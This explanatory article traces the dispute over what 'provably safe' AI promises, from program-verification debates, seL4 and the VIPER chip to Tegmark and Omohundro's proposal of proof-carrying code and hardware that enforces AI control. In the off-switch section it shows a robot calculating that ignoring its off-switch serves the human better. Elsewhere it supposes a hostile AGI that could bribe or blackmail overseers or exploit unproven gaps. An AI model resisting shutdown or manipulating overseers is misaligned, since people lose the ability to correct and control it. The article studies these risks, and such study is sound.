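# "Provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI: the dispute over what the words promise

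## What a proof about a system establishes

"Provably safe AI" and "guaranteed safe AI" name two overlapping research proposals. Under both, developers would show mathematically, not just by testing, that a powerful AI system stays within stated limits. Max Tegmark of MIT and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued for provably safe AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They wanted AI systems and the hardware around them to act only with a checked proof of compliance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. Critics say that anyone who uses either name promises more than a proof can establish about the physical world. Advocates answer that their claims were always relative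 to a model and a specification.

Who is right depends partly on what a proof about a machine establishes. Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a formally described system meets a formally stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is a yes or a no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

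### A lift door

Take a lift controller with a single requirement: the door must never be open while the cabin is moving. The door is open or closed and the cabin is still or moving, which makes four states, one of them forbidden. Four signals can reach the controller:

- *open*: the door opens, provided the cabin is still.
- *close*: the door closes.
- *go*: the cabin starts, provided the door is closed.
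- *arrive*: the cabin stops.

A signal whose condition fails changes nothing. The lift begins with its door closed and its cabin still. Here is every move it can make from a permitted state:

| State | *open* | *close* | *go* | *arrive* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed, still | open, still | no change | closed, moving | no change |
| open, still | no change | closed, still | no change | no change |
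| closed, moving | no change | no change | no change | closed, still |

None of the twelve entries is "open, moving". The starting state is permitted, and every signal leads from a permitted state to another permitted state or back to the same one. These facts are enough to prove that no sequence of signals, however long, can reach the forbidden state. A tester who cannot see inside the controller would need 4²⁰ runs, about 1.1 trillion, to try every sequence of twenty signals, and would still not know whether a sequence of twenty-one could reach it.

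Real systems have far too many states to list in a table, but the same principle applies. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that in model checking, a program takes a model that defines all possible executions of a system and checks the property against each one. Logicians write the result as M ⊨ S, "the model M satisfies the specification S".

### What the proof takes for granted

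Suppose the real controller can receive *open* and *go* in the same clock tick, and that it applies both rules to the state it read at the start of the tick. The door is closed, so the cabin may start, and the cabin is still, so the door may open. The lift then moves off with its door open. The proof remains correct, because the table has no column for two signals at once. The lift can also move with its door open if a sensor reports "closed" while a suitcase is holding the door.

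The model gap is the difference between the real world and the world model, which is the mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers can narrow the gap by adding detail to the model. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes writing finer models of the changed parts of ZooKeeper, a distributed software system, and finding six severe bugs.

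A different failure can occur even when the model has no faults. The requirement doesn't cover floors, so the controller may open the door onto a wall when the cabin stops between two floors. It also allows the door to close on somebody's arm, and a controller that never opens the door meets it. This is the specification gap, the difference between the written specification and what people mean by "safe". The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Sciduction* (2012) reports that specifications in industrial practice are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent.

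The program that checked the table may also have a bug, or the chip that runs the controller may flip a bit.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had machine-checked proofs of correctness. Eleven were in the thin layer of code between the verified part and its surroundings, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about networks and disks. One server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Two bugs were in specifications and three in the verification tools, including one where a badly timed signal could make the tool accept incorrect programs. The team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, after more than eight months of work that included a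 deliberate search for them. Three research prototypes are a small sample, as the team acknowledges, but the results are roughly what the lift example would lead one to expect.

### Two readings of "provably safe"

Someone who says "this lift is provably safe" may mean that the lift is safe relative to a model M and a specification S, so that if both are right, the door will never be open while the cabin moves. Or the speaker may mean that nobody will come to harm. The proof fully supports the first, conditional claim. The second claim also requires that the real lift does nothing harmful that M leaves out, that S excludes every harm people care about, and that the checker and the hardware worked. These premises cannot be deduced within M. People establish them by inspection, measurement and experience, and can be wrong about them.

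Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish deductive statements, which follow from axioms, from inductive ones, which rest on observation. A proof of security is deductive, while a claim that a deployed system is secure is inductive. No event in the world can therefore refute a sound proof. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which an attacker changes one memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. Proofs about software typically assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack violates that assumption, so it can compromise the computer even though the proof is still sound.

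They suspect that specialists who read "proved secure" add "up to modelling assumptions", while many non-experts take the phrase to mean secure against every possible attack. As evidence, they report that in February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The count is crude, since it would also include a page *denying* that seL4 is unhackable. But the seL4 community evidently thinks the misreading is common enough to correct. In a talk about the kernel, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick crosses out the inference from "verified" to "0 bugs".

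The conditional guarantee is still useful. An inspector who trusts the lift proof can stop worrying about sequences of button presses and focus on checking the sensor and the clock tick. Murray and van Oorschot cite an earlier statement that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the requirement in the model. It is complete if it certifies every system that meets the requirement. Where safety is at stake, designers would rather give up some completeness than soundness, because rejecting a safe system is less harmful than certifying a dangerous one.

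The choice of model involves the same trade. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so anything that never happens in the model never happens in reality. The lift table already over-approximates in this way. It allows passengers to press buttons in any order at any speed, which covers whatever real passengers do, and it allows *arrive* to come in while the cabin is standing still.

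A model that allows more behaviour than the real system can also raise false alarms. If the model includes a fifth event, "the brake slips", which sets the cabin moving whether the door is open or closed, the verifier finds a two-step counterexample: the door opens, then the brake slips. Whether this is a real danger or a false alarm depends on whether the actual brake can slip, which logic cannot settle. According to Seshia and colleagues, such over-approximate models usually work well for things like device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice, and they doubt that anyone could list all the variables such a model needs.

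### Proofs, probability bounds and test results

When a verifier cannot prove that a system will never fail, it may be able to put an upper bound on the probability of failure. This bound is sound if the true probability does not exceed it.

Suppose the lift has two door sensors, and each reports an open door as closed on at most one trip in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail together on at most one trip in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use this arithmetic for redundant components, and they also give a simple formula for the way model error eats into a proof over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

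(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, the lift is safe with probability at least 0.999 over a thousand trips, and at least 0.37 over a million. These figures depend on ε, which assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If a single power fault can disable both, the calculation is invalid. Murray and van Oorschot are wary of assigning numbers to the assumptions of security proofs in this way, at least without large amounts of data to check the numbers against.

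An estimate from testing is weaker still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one per million miles, there would still be about a 37% chance of a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test supports only a claim that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay as they were during the test. They point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

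All three kinds of evidence depend on assumptions about the world, but the proof requires none about which of the modelled inputs will occur. This matters most when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is cheap

The lift proof was easy to find because every step from a state that met the requirement led to another state that met it. Usually this is not the case. Suppose we add a lock and change the rules so that *go* works only when the lock is on, the lock engages only when the door is closed and releases only when the cabin is still, and *open* works only when the lock is off. The lift is still safe, but the old proof no longer works. The state "door open, cabin still, lock on" meets the requirement, but *go* would then move the cabin with the door open. The lift can never reach that state, but this now has to be proved. The proof needs a stronger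 statement that remains true after every step: whenever the cabin moves, the lock is on, and whenever the lock is on, the door is closed. Such a statement is called an invariant. Finding one takes insight, but checking it case by case is then routine.

Tegmark and Omohundro explain why a proof is harder to find than to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Checking a given string only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. For the proof language MetaMath, they note, a 300-line Python program does this in time proportional to the length of the proof. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. With two symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40, but only about 2.1 million candidates in total for two separate halves of length 20. Their proposal relies heavily on checking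 being easier than finding, because this would let people accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust, as long as they trust the small checker.

Understanding the statement that the checker has approved still takes a lot of work. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

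### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a kernel, the core program of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers finished a proof of functional correctness in 2009, establishing that the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. For some configurations, later proofs extend this result to the binary code that the processor runs and show that applications cannot read or change one another's data without permission.

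The developers publish their own account of what all this rests on, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The items are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines in the ARM version, with a similar amount on other processors, which the proof takes to be correct.
- **Hardware.** It works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hardware management.** The kernel handles the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
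- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its initial state, and the proof begins after they have run.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for the kernel's own memory access, but the proof does not force that list to be complete, and they ask readers to trust them on it.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
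- **Side channels.** For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers write of the last item, "We know this not to be the case." The model omits timing channels, for example, so the theorem that secrets do not leak covers only the channels the model includes. The developers also name two assumptions about the proof itself, that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly, but they advise anyone inclined to worry to focus on the list instead. They write that even with a mathematical proof, there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

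The kernel's track record fits that advice. The project's page on seL4's proofs reports no functional-correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. They still test the verified code, mainly to check that the specification matches what they intended. This is the project's account of its own product, but Fonseca and colleagues, an outside team, found the same distribution of faults in other people's systems.

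Murray and van Oorschot describe a gap between the hardware model and the real processor that affected one of seL4's own theorems. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team that included Murray completed a proof that the kernel could keep information from flowing between separated programs. The team cautioned in print that the theorem might miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the ARM platform they had verified. The kernel failed to clear a small item of state when switching between programs, and one program could in principle use it to signal to another. The theorem was still true, because the hardware model had left out this item, which the kernel made no use of. Within months, work began on proofs over a much fuller model of the ARM processor, to find out whether the kernel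 ought to clear any other state.

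## Earlier disputes over "proved" and "provable", 1979 to 2022

When the seL4 team finished its first proof in 2009, computer scientists had been arguing for thirty years about what such a proof is worth. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces program verification further back, to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. By the 1970s, advocates hoped to do the same for the software people used, and that hope provoked the first famous attack on the practice.

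### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) began their argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* with mathematics. They argued that published proofs often turn out to be wrong, although outsiders think a proof makes a theorem certain. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Almost nobody writes out the full formal deduction. On their account, mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and other people have proved the theorem again in their own way, generalised it and used it elsewhere.

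They argued that a program verification cannot go through any of this because it is long, shallow and unreadable. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. Nobody would read the verification, so nobody would find its errors or reuse its ideas, and people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

Advocates replied that verification was young, and that they could prove small algorithms correct now and assemble the results into large systems later. De Millo and colleagues did not believe that large systems are made of small algorithms. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. By one estimate, over half the code in production software dealt with user interfaces and error messages, for which no tidy specification exists. Specifications changed daily, and changing a single line might invalidate a proof.

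They then supposed that somebody had built an automatic verifier and that it printed "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what it would do outside its limits. Somebody also has to turn an informal requirement into a formal one, and no proof covers that step, which is the specification gap. They even expected the verifier's output to do harm, because designers who believe that a system cannot fail leave out the safeguards. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had written, for example, that they made no special provision for run-time errors, since verified programs should not have any.

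The article pleased some practitioners. In a letter to the editor in November 1979, Pomerantz thanked the journal for explaining why he need not look into correctness proofs for his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, answered in the same issue. In a later note on his letter, he says De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. His main complaint is that they contrasted a sensible engineering approach without verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive advocates, though he adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them. Omohundro later said that the 1979 paper had set computing back.

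Part of the argument has since failed. De Millo and colleagues predicted that for a real-life program the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'", and seL4 is a counterexample. They also assumed that people must read a proof before they can trust it, but verifiers came to rely on small programs that can check even tedious proofs. Their warning about what "VERIFIED" means has held up well, and the seL4 developers give nearly the same warning about their own proofs.

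### Abstract programs and running machines

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a more radical objection. James Fetzer was a philosopher, and he did not care whether proofs were long or dull. He thought that verification rested on an equivocation, because "program" can refer to two different things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deductive proof establishes that a conclusion follows from axioms. It suits algorithms, which are logical structures.
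2. A program running on a computer is a cause with physical effects. What happens depends on the compiler, the chip and the power supply as well as on the algorithm.
3. People learn what causes do by observation, and observation can always mislead them.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when it runs.

He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". In the lift example, the algorithm is the table of moves, not the physical lift in the shaft.

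The replies were angry. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had printed Fetzer's article, said the article was not serious scholarship and attacked the editors for publishing it. Its substantive point was that Fetzer had misdescribed the field, since verification was never supposed to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered in a later exchange on the Usenet discussion network that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

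If both sides meant what they wrote, they barely disagreed about the logic. The article's critics accepted that a proof gives no absolute guarantee, and Fetzer accepted that proofs about models can be useful. The remaining question was whether anyone had in fact claimed more for proofs. Lamport's remark about naive advocates suggests that some had, and a microprocessor then on sale was another possible example.

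### What the VIPER team had proved

VIPER was a 32-bit microprocessor for uses in which a computer fault could kill somebody. W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it halt when it detected an error. They wrote much of its specification in a logical language so that others could prove things about the design.

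NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which began with what people had claimed for the chip. In 1987 Cullyer and Pygott wrote that formal methods had been used to prove that the "gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification", which is a claim about the circuit design. A 1988 advertisement for seminars promised "a proof that the chip conforms to it", a claim about the physical chip.

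RSRE had described VIPER at four levels. The top level is a function that gives the effect of one instruction on the memory and the visible registers. The major-state level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block level describes units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit. The gate level is the circuit that the manufacturers produced. To prove the 1987 claim, RSRE needed an unbroken chain of proof from the top level to the gates.

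| Link | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | A hand proof by Cullyer, then a machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn | Cohn's proof is complete, and it showed that the hand proof was invalid |
| Major state to block | None | No proof |
| Top level to block | An analysis by Cohn | Unfinished |
| Block to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

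Cohn worked at the University of Cambridge, which had a contract from RSRE for the formal proofs. Her complete proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) wrote that the result "does not actually ensure very much" about the microprocessor. The same expression stands for the arithmetic-logic unit at both levels of description, so the proof did not check the unit's internal workings, and a VIPER that added incorrectly could have passed.

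The block level does describe the arithmetic. Cohn derived what each instruction does to the registers of the block model, assuming that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always answers in time. She needed these assumptions because the top level leaves out both events. Leaving out memory failure is awkward for a safety-critical chip, since stopping when memory fails was one of its safety features. Cohn did not finish showing that the derived results match the top level, because money was short and nobody had yet developed the necessary theory of bit strings for her proof assistant. She gave the results to the designers, who read them and found no obvious mistakes.

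The last link, from blocks to gates, relied on a method called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low regardless of the other input, so one test covers both values of the other. With enough of these savings, a few thousand patterns may cover every possible input, and simulating them is then as good as a proof. But RSRE never proved that its patterns covered every input. According to Brock and Hunt, checking the carry output of an *n*-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, or about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic-logic unit in eight four-bit slices and used ordinary engineering arguments for how the slices fit together.

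Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". But they thought that the designers had specified the chip more thoroughly than usual practice would have allowed, and that it had been well tested in the normal engineering sense.

Cohn argued that the claim about the chip would have failed even if every link had been complete, because logic applies only to descriptions of a physical device and of what its designers had in mind, and nobody can prove that those descriptions are accurate. One of her examples was the major-state model, in which the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Another was her own first version of the block model, in which she had swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from it and found the mistake later, by chance inspection.

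None of the errors in RSRE's models appeared in the manufactured chips. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents, and the chips were already in production when Cohn began. This weakens the case for the proof, because if a mistake in the model need not reach the chip, a correct model is little evidence that the chip is correct.

Kershaw, the project leader, accepted much of this in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report. He remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests, but he agreed with Fetzer that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. He thought this applied only to hardware, because hardware wears out and breaks. Fetzer would hardly have exempted software, since a running program is also a physical process.

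### From the marketing to the High Court

In 1987 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleagues predicted a court case over what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie (1993) reports in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* that the case came in 1991, when Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry of Defence, sued the Ministry. The company complained, among other things, that the design had not been proved in the way the Ministry had represented.

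The dispute also reached Parliament. In April 1988, a defence minister expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). In May 1991, the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the Ministry's "premature announcements" of the chip's reliability. The minister replied that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense, but that its designers had used the best methods available and nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). He added that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control was using the chip, and declined to say more because of the legal proceedings.

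This answer understates the problem by presenting it as theoreticians wanting a stricter proof than engineers need. Only one of the four links in the table had a complete formal proof, and the advertised claim about the chip went beyond all four.

The lawsuit had ended by early June 1991 without a judgment on what a seller may call proved. Later that month, Hansard records Dalyell asking about Charter's liquidators. In *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), MacKenzie presented the affair as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he distinguished the formal proof of the logicians, in which every step follows an explicit rule, from the rigorous argument that persuades mathematicians. Under the second idea, the VIPER team's informal reasoning might count for something. MacKenzie also thought that commerce and regulation tempt specialists to claim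 certainty, and that specialists should resist. Buyers want a yes or a no, and a qualified claim such as "verified at the major-state level, assuming no resets" is hard to advertise.

### "Provably" enters the argument about AI

Early writers on AI safety knew about these problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, hoped to put the design of advanced AI on mathematical foundations. People often described its aim as "provably Friendly" AI, where "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for humans. In October 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a post titled *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

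His comparison was with cryptography, where "provably secure" had been in use since Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979. The scheme is a simple example of where the phrase misleads. The receiver publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and the sender encrypts a message *m* as the remainder of *m*² after division by *n*. Decrypting it requires finding a square root modulo *n*. Rabin proved that anybody who can do this efficiently can also factor *n* efficiently, which mathematicians believe is infeasible when *n* is large.

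The proof turns a decryption method into a factoring method. For example, if *n* = 77, squaring 10 and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 23. The decryption method then returns one of the four square roots of 23 modulo 77, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If it returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. A randomly chosen starting number works half the time.

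But the receiver also has a decryption method. An attacker who can get the receiver to decrypt a number of the attacker's choosing, and can see the result, can obtain the secret key by following the same steps that prove the scheme "provably secure". Rabin's theorem is still true, but it concerns an attacker who has only the public number and the encrypted message, and a real attacker may have more.

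Muehlhauser applied this lesson to AI, arguing that a safety proof depends on its assumptions and its definition of safety, and that people can make mistakes in the proof itself. He still wanted proofs, because a system with a proof deserves more confidence than the same system without one. He was reading "provably safe" conditionally ten years before Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, although many people associated his institute with the unconditional reading.

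In 2010 Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence (AI with a breadth of ability like a human's), had gone further, doubting that "provably safe" general AI is feasible at all. He observed that proofs concern mathematical computers, while real computers obey physics. Scientists revise physics from time to time, so a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant. This is Fetzer's argument with a more dramatic example. The row-hammer attack is a better example because it required no new physics and exploited a property of existing chips that the proofs had left out.

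Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville quoted Goertzel's doubt in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argued that humans will not be able to control advanced AI fully. He had earlier argued that verification leads to an endless regress, because a verifier is itself a program or a person and must be verified too. The regress is real, but it does not show how much doubt remains. One can stop at a checker of a few hundred lines and have many people inspect it. The three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show that some risk is left, but it is much smaller than the risk of trusting the whole system unchecked.

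Sceptics such as Yampolskiy also appeal to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as never issuing a forbidden command. The theorem still allows a developer to give up completeness and reject every program that comes without a valid proof. The harder question for the advocates seems to be whether any AI system powerful enough to be useful will be among the programs that pass, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

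### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, used the word most prominently in these years. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He called the goal "provably beneficial" AI. He hoped for a theorem that a machine built in a certain way will, with high probability, behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same resources could.

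*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper from his group, gives a small example of this type of theorem. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to a human. If it acts at once, the expected value is 10. If it first lets the human switch it off, and the human knows which case holds and chooses correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so the expected value is half of 60, or 30. In general, a robot that aims only to satisfy the human's preferences, and is uncertain about them, never lowers the expected value by deferring to such a human, so it has no reason to disable its off-switch.

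The result assumes that the human chooses correctly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *p* in either case, deferring is worth 30 − 50*p*. Once *p* exceeds 0.4, this is less than 10, and the robot calculates that it would do better for her by ignoring the switch. The mathematics is correct, but its assumption may not hold for small children or people in a panic.

In the same book, Russell himself warned that a conclusion proved from assumptions that do not hold in the real world may be false there. His proposal spares designers from writing down in advance everything that people care about, but it moves the specification gap to their account of how human behaviour reveals human preferences. If that account is wrong, the machine may learn the wrong preferences with great confidence.

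Some researchers included the condition in their definition. In 2022, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published a version of their 2016 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, which had also published De Millo and colleagues and Fetzer. They described verified AI as a goal and explicitly sought assurances relative to mathematically specified requirements. Meanwhile, Russell's research centre at Berkeley kept "provably beneficial systems" in its mission statement and left the assumptions to longer texts.

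## 2023: the claim that AI can be made provably safe

Russell hoped for a theorem about a machine's aims. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro instead proposed proving properties of the code a machine runs and the equipment it can reach, whatever its aims. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and assumed that some of it would be hostile, or would work for hostile people. AI companies were training their models to respect human preferences, but could not control what other people did with openly released models. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted protection that would hold against an opponent more intelligent than any human. They thought only mathematical proof could provide it, because no opponent, however intelligent, can derive a false statement from true axioms.

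### Five terms

The paper introduces a small vocabulary, most of it built on the word "provable":

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mix of these that provably meets certain formal specifications | All the examples below |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets certain formal specifications | A lock that opens only for the correct key; a plane that will not fly into buildings |
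| Proof-carrying code | Software that supplies a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications | The only programs that a compliant AI chip would run |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it | A controller inside a drone, a robot or a factory |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change provable contracts | Voting rules for updating a contract |

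Proof-carrying code is the oldest of these ideas. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s to verify modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro thought that machine learning could extend it much further by finding proofs too complex for people to discover.

A provable contract generalises the "smart contract", a program on a blockchain that completes a transaction once certain conditions hold. One application in the paper is to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In this scheme, which the authors credit to Anthony Aguirre, a GPU works only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. The contract checks the signature on the latest token, reads a clock, and lets the chip run only if the token is still valid. If each token lasts an hour and the issuer stops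 sending them, every such chip stops within the hour.

This specification is short and doesn't require a definition of harm. The guarantee still depends on a trustworthy clock, unforgeable signatures, and a casing that keeps attackers away from the checker. It also doesn't cover chips that lack the contract, which is why the authors wanted a global standard.

On 6 October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, released *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, a two-hour podcast interview. Omohundro wanted people to write the rules but take no part in applying them, because people are slow and an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. He wanted to prove that the actions a model proposes are safe: "We want to limit actions, not necessarily thoughts." He was not proposing to prove things about large language models themselves, since he said nobody may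 ever understand them well enough.

The paper proposes checking proofs that an AI's actions are safe. It also makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the only AGI that anyone deploys consists of proof-carrying code. Checking actions is more feasible because it requires no understanding of the AI, and even a deceptive model could submit a proof. But the checker still needs a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones, and an accurate description of what each action would cause. Proof-carrying AGI needs both of these, plus a program that is as capable as the best AI and simple enough to verify.

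### From a trained network to checked code

The authors describe a path with three steps:

1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns these into proof-carrying code.
3. A global industry standard requires hardware and operating systems to run only code that proves its own compliance, with specifications that match the risk.

The authors wanted humans to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. AI would write the code and find the proofs. Human teams had done both for seL4, but with enormous effort. The authors cited two systems as grounds for optimism: one from OpenAI that proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath collection in 2020, and one from Meta that proved 82.6% in 2022. People had already stated and proved those theorems, so the figures are weaker evidence about new software, for which somebody must first find the right statement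 to prove.

Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would come first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. The paper compared the resulting policy to drug approval. Just as a company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a drug, an AI developer would have to show that its system meets agreed standards. But enforcement would be automatic, because the hardware would run only systems that met those standards.

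They expected that the deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, a view they called controversial. They wrote that the inner workings of a language model "appear far too messy" for easy formal verification. They also argued that replacing the network after training need not reduce performance. A neural network learns well because its output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so the training program can calculate which small adjustments will reduce the error. A search through ordinary programs can't be guided this way, because changing one character usually breaks a program. But once training is over, the network is just one way to compute an answer, and ordinary code might compute the same answer as quickly.

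To get that code, one could ask the AI to write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. The authors worried that only an AGI might be able to do this, and that by then it could be too late. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internals to work out which algorithms it uses. A second AI would examine the first one's network and rewrite the algorithms it finds as code.

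*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a short talk that its host FAR AI dates to 9 December, describes a small demonstration of this route by Tegmark and Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes its input step by step, to add binary numbers. An automated tool then examined the network and produced a Python program that does the same job by looping over the digits and carrying where necessary. They translated this program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

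The demonstration shows that the full method can work in at least one case. But addition is close to the easiest possible case, because its specification fits on one line and its algorithm is short and familiar. Nobody has a one-line specification for a good summary of a legal document, and if a network writes such summaries by combining millions of loose regularities, there may be no compact program to extract. Tegmark responded by predicting that the vast majority of a language model's parameters store facts. Researchers could then move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that contains the algorithms. The whole case for proof-carrying AGI seems to depend on whether that part is small and orderly, which the addition demonstration does not test.

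*Provably Safe AI* (2023), a post of 5 October on the blog Bayesian Investor that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, raises a problem with the third step. If powerful GPUs run only proven code, it is unclear how anyone could train a new network on them, because training involves running the network before anyone has proved anything about it. The blogger suggests that, instead of proving anything about the network before training, developers might prove that nothing about it can leave the training run except through the verification process. But they still could not freely test a rejected network to find out why its proof had failed.

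### The argument that this is the "only path"

The paper's full title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The authors' argument for this begins with a theorem of Kurt Gödel:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
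3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that people need an actual proof. Infrastructure might in theory be safe without one, but its users would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. They thought a proof was worth a very large expense, and asked whether human survival might justify spending $1 trillion or even $50 trillion.

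The argument has a problem in its second step. In Gödel's theorem, a "model" is any structure in which all the axioms are true, whereas an engineer's world model is a description. If the description leaves something open, many different structures will fit it.

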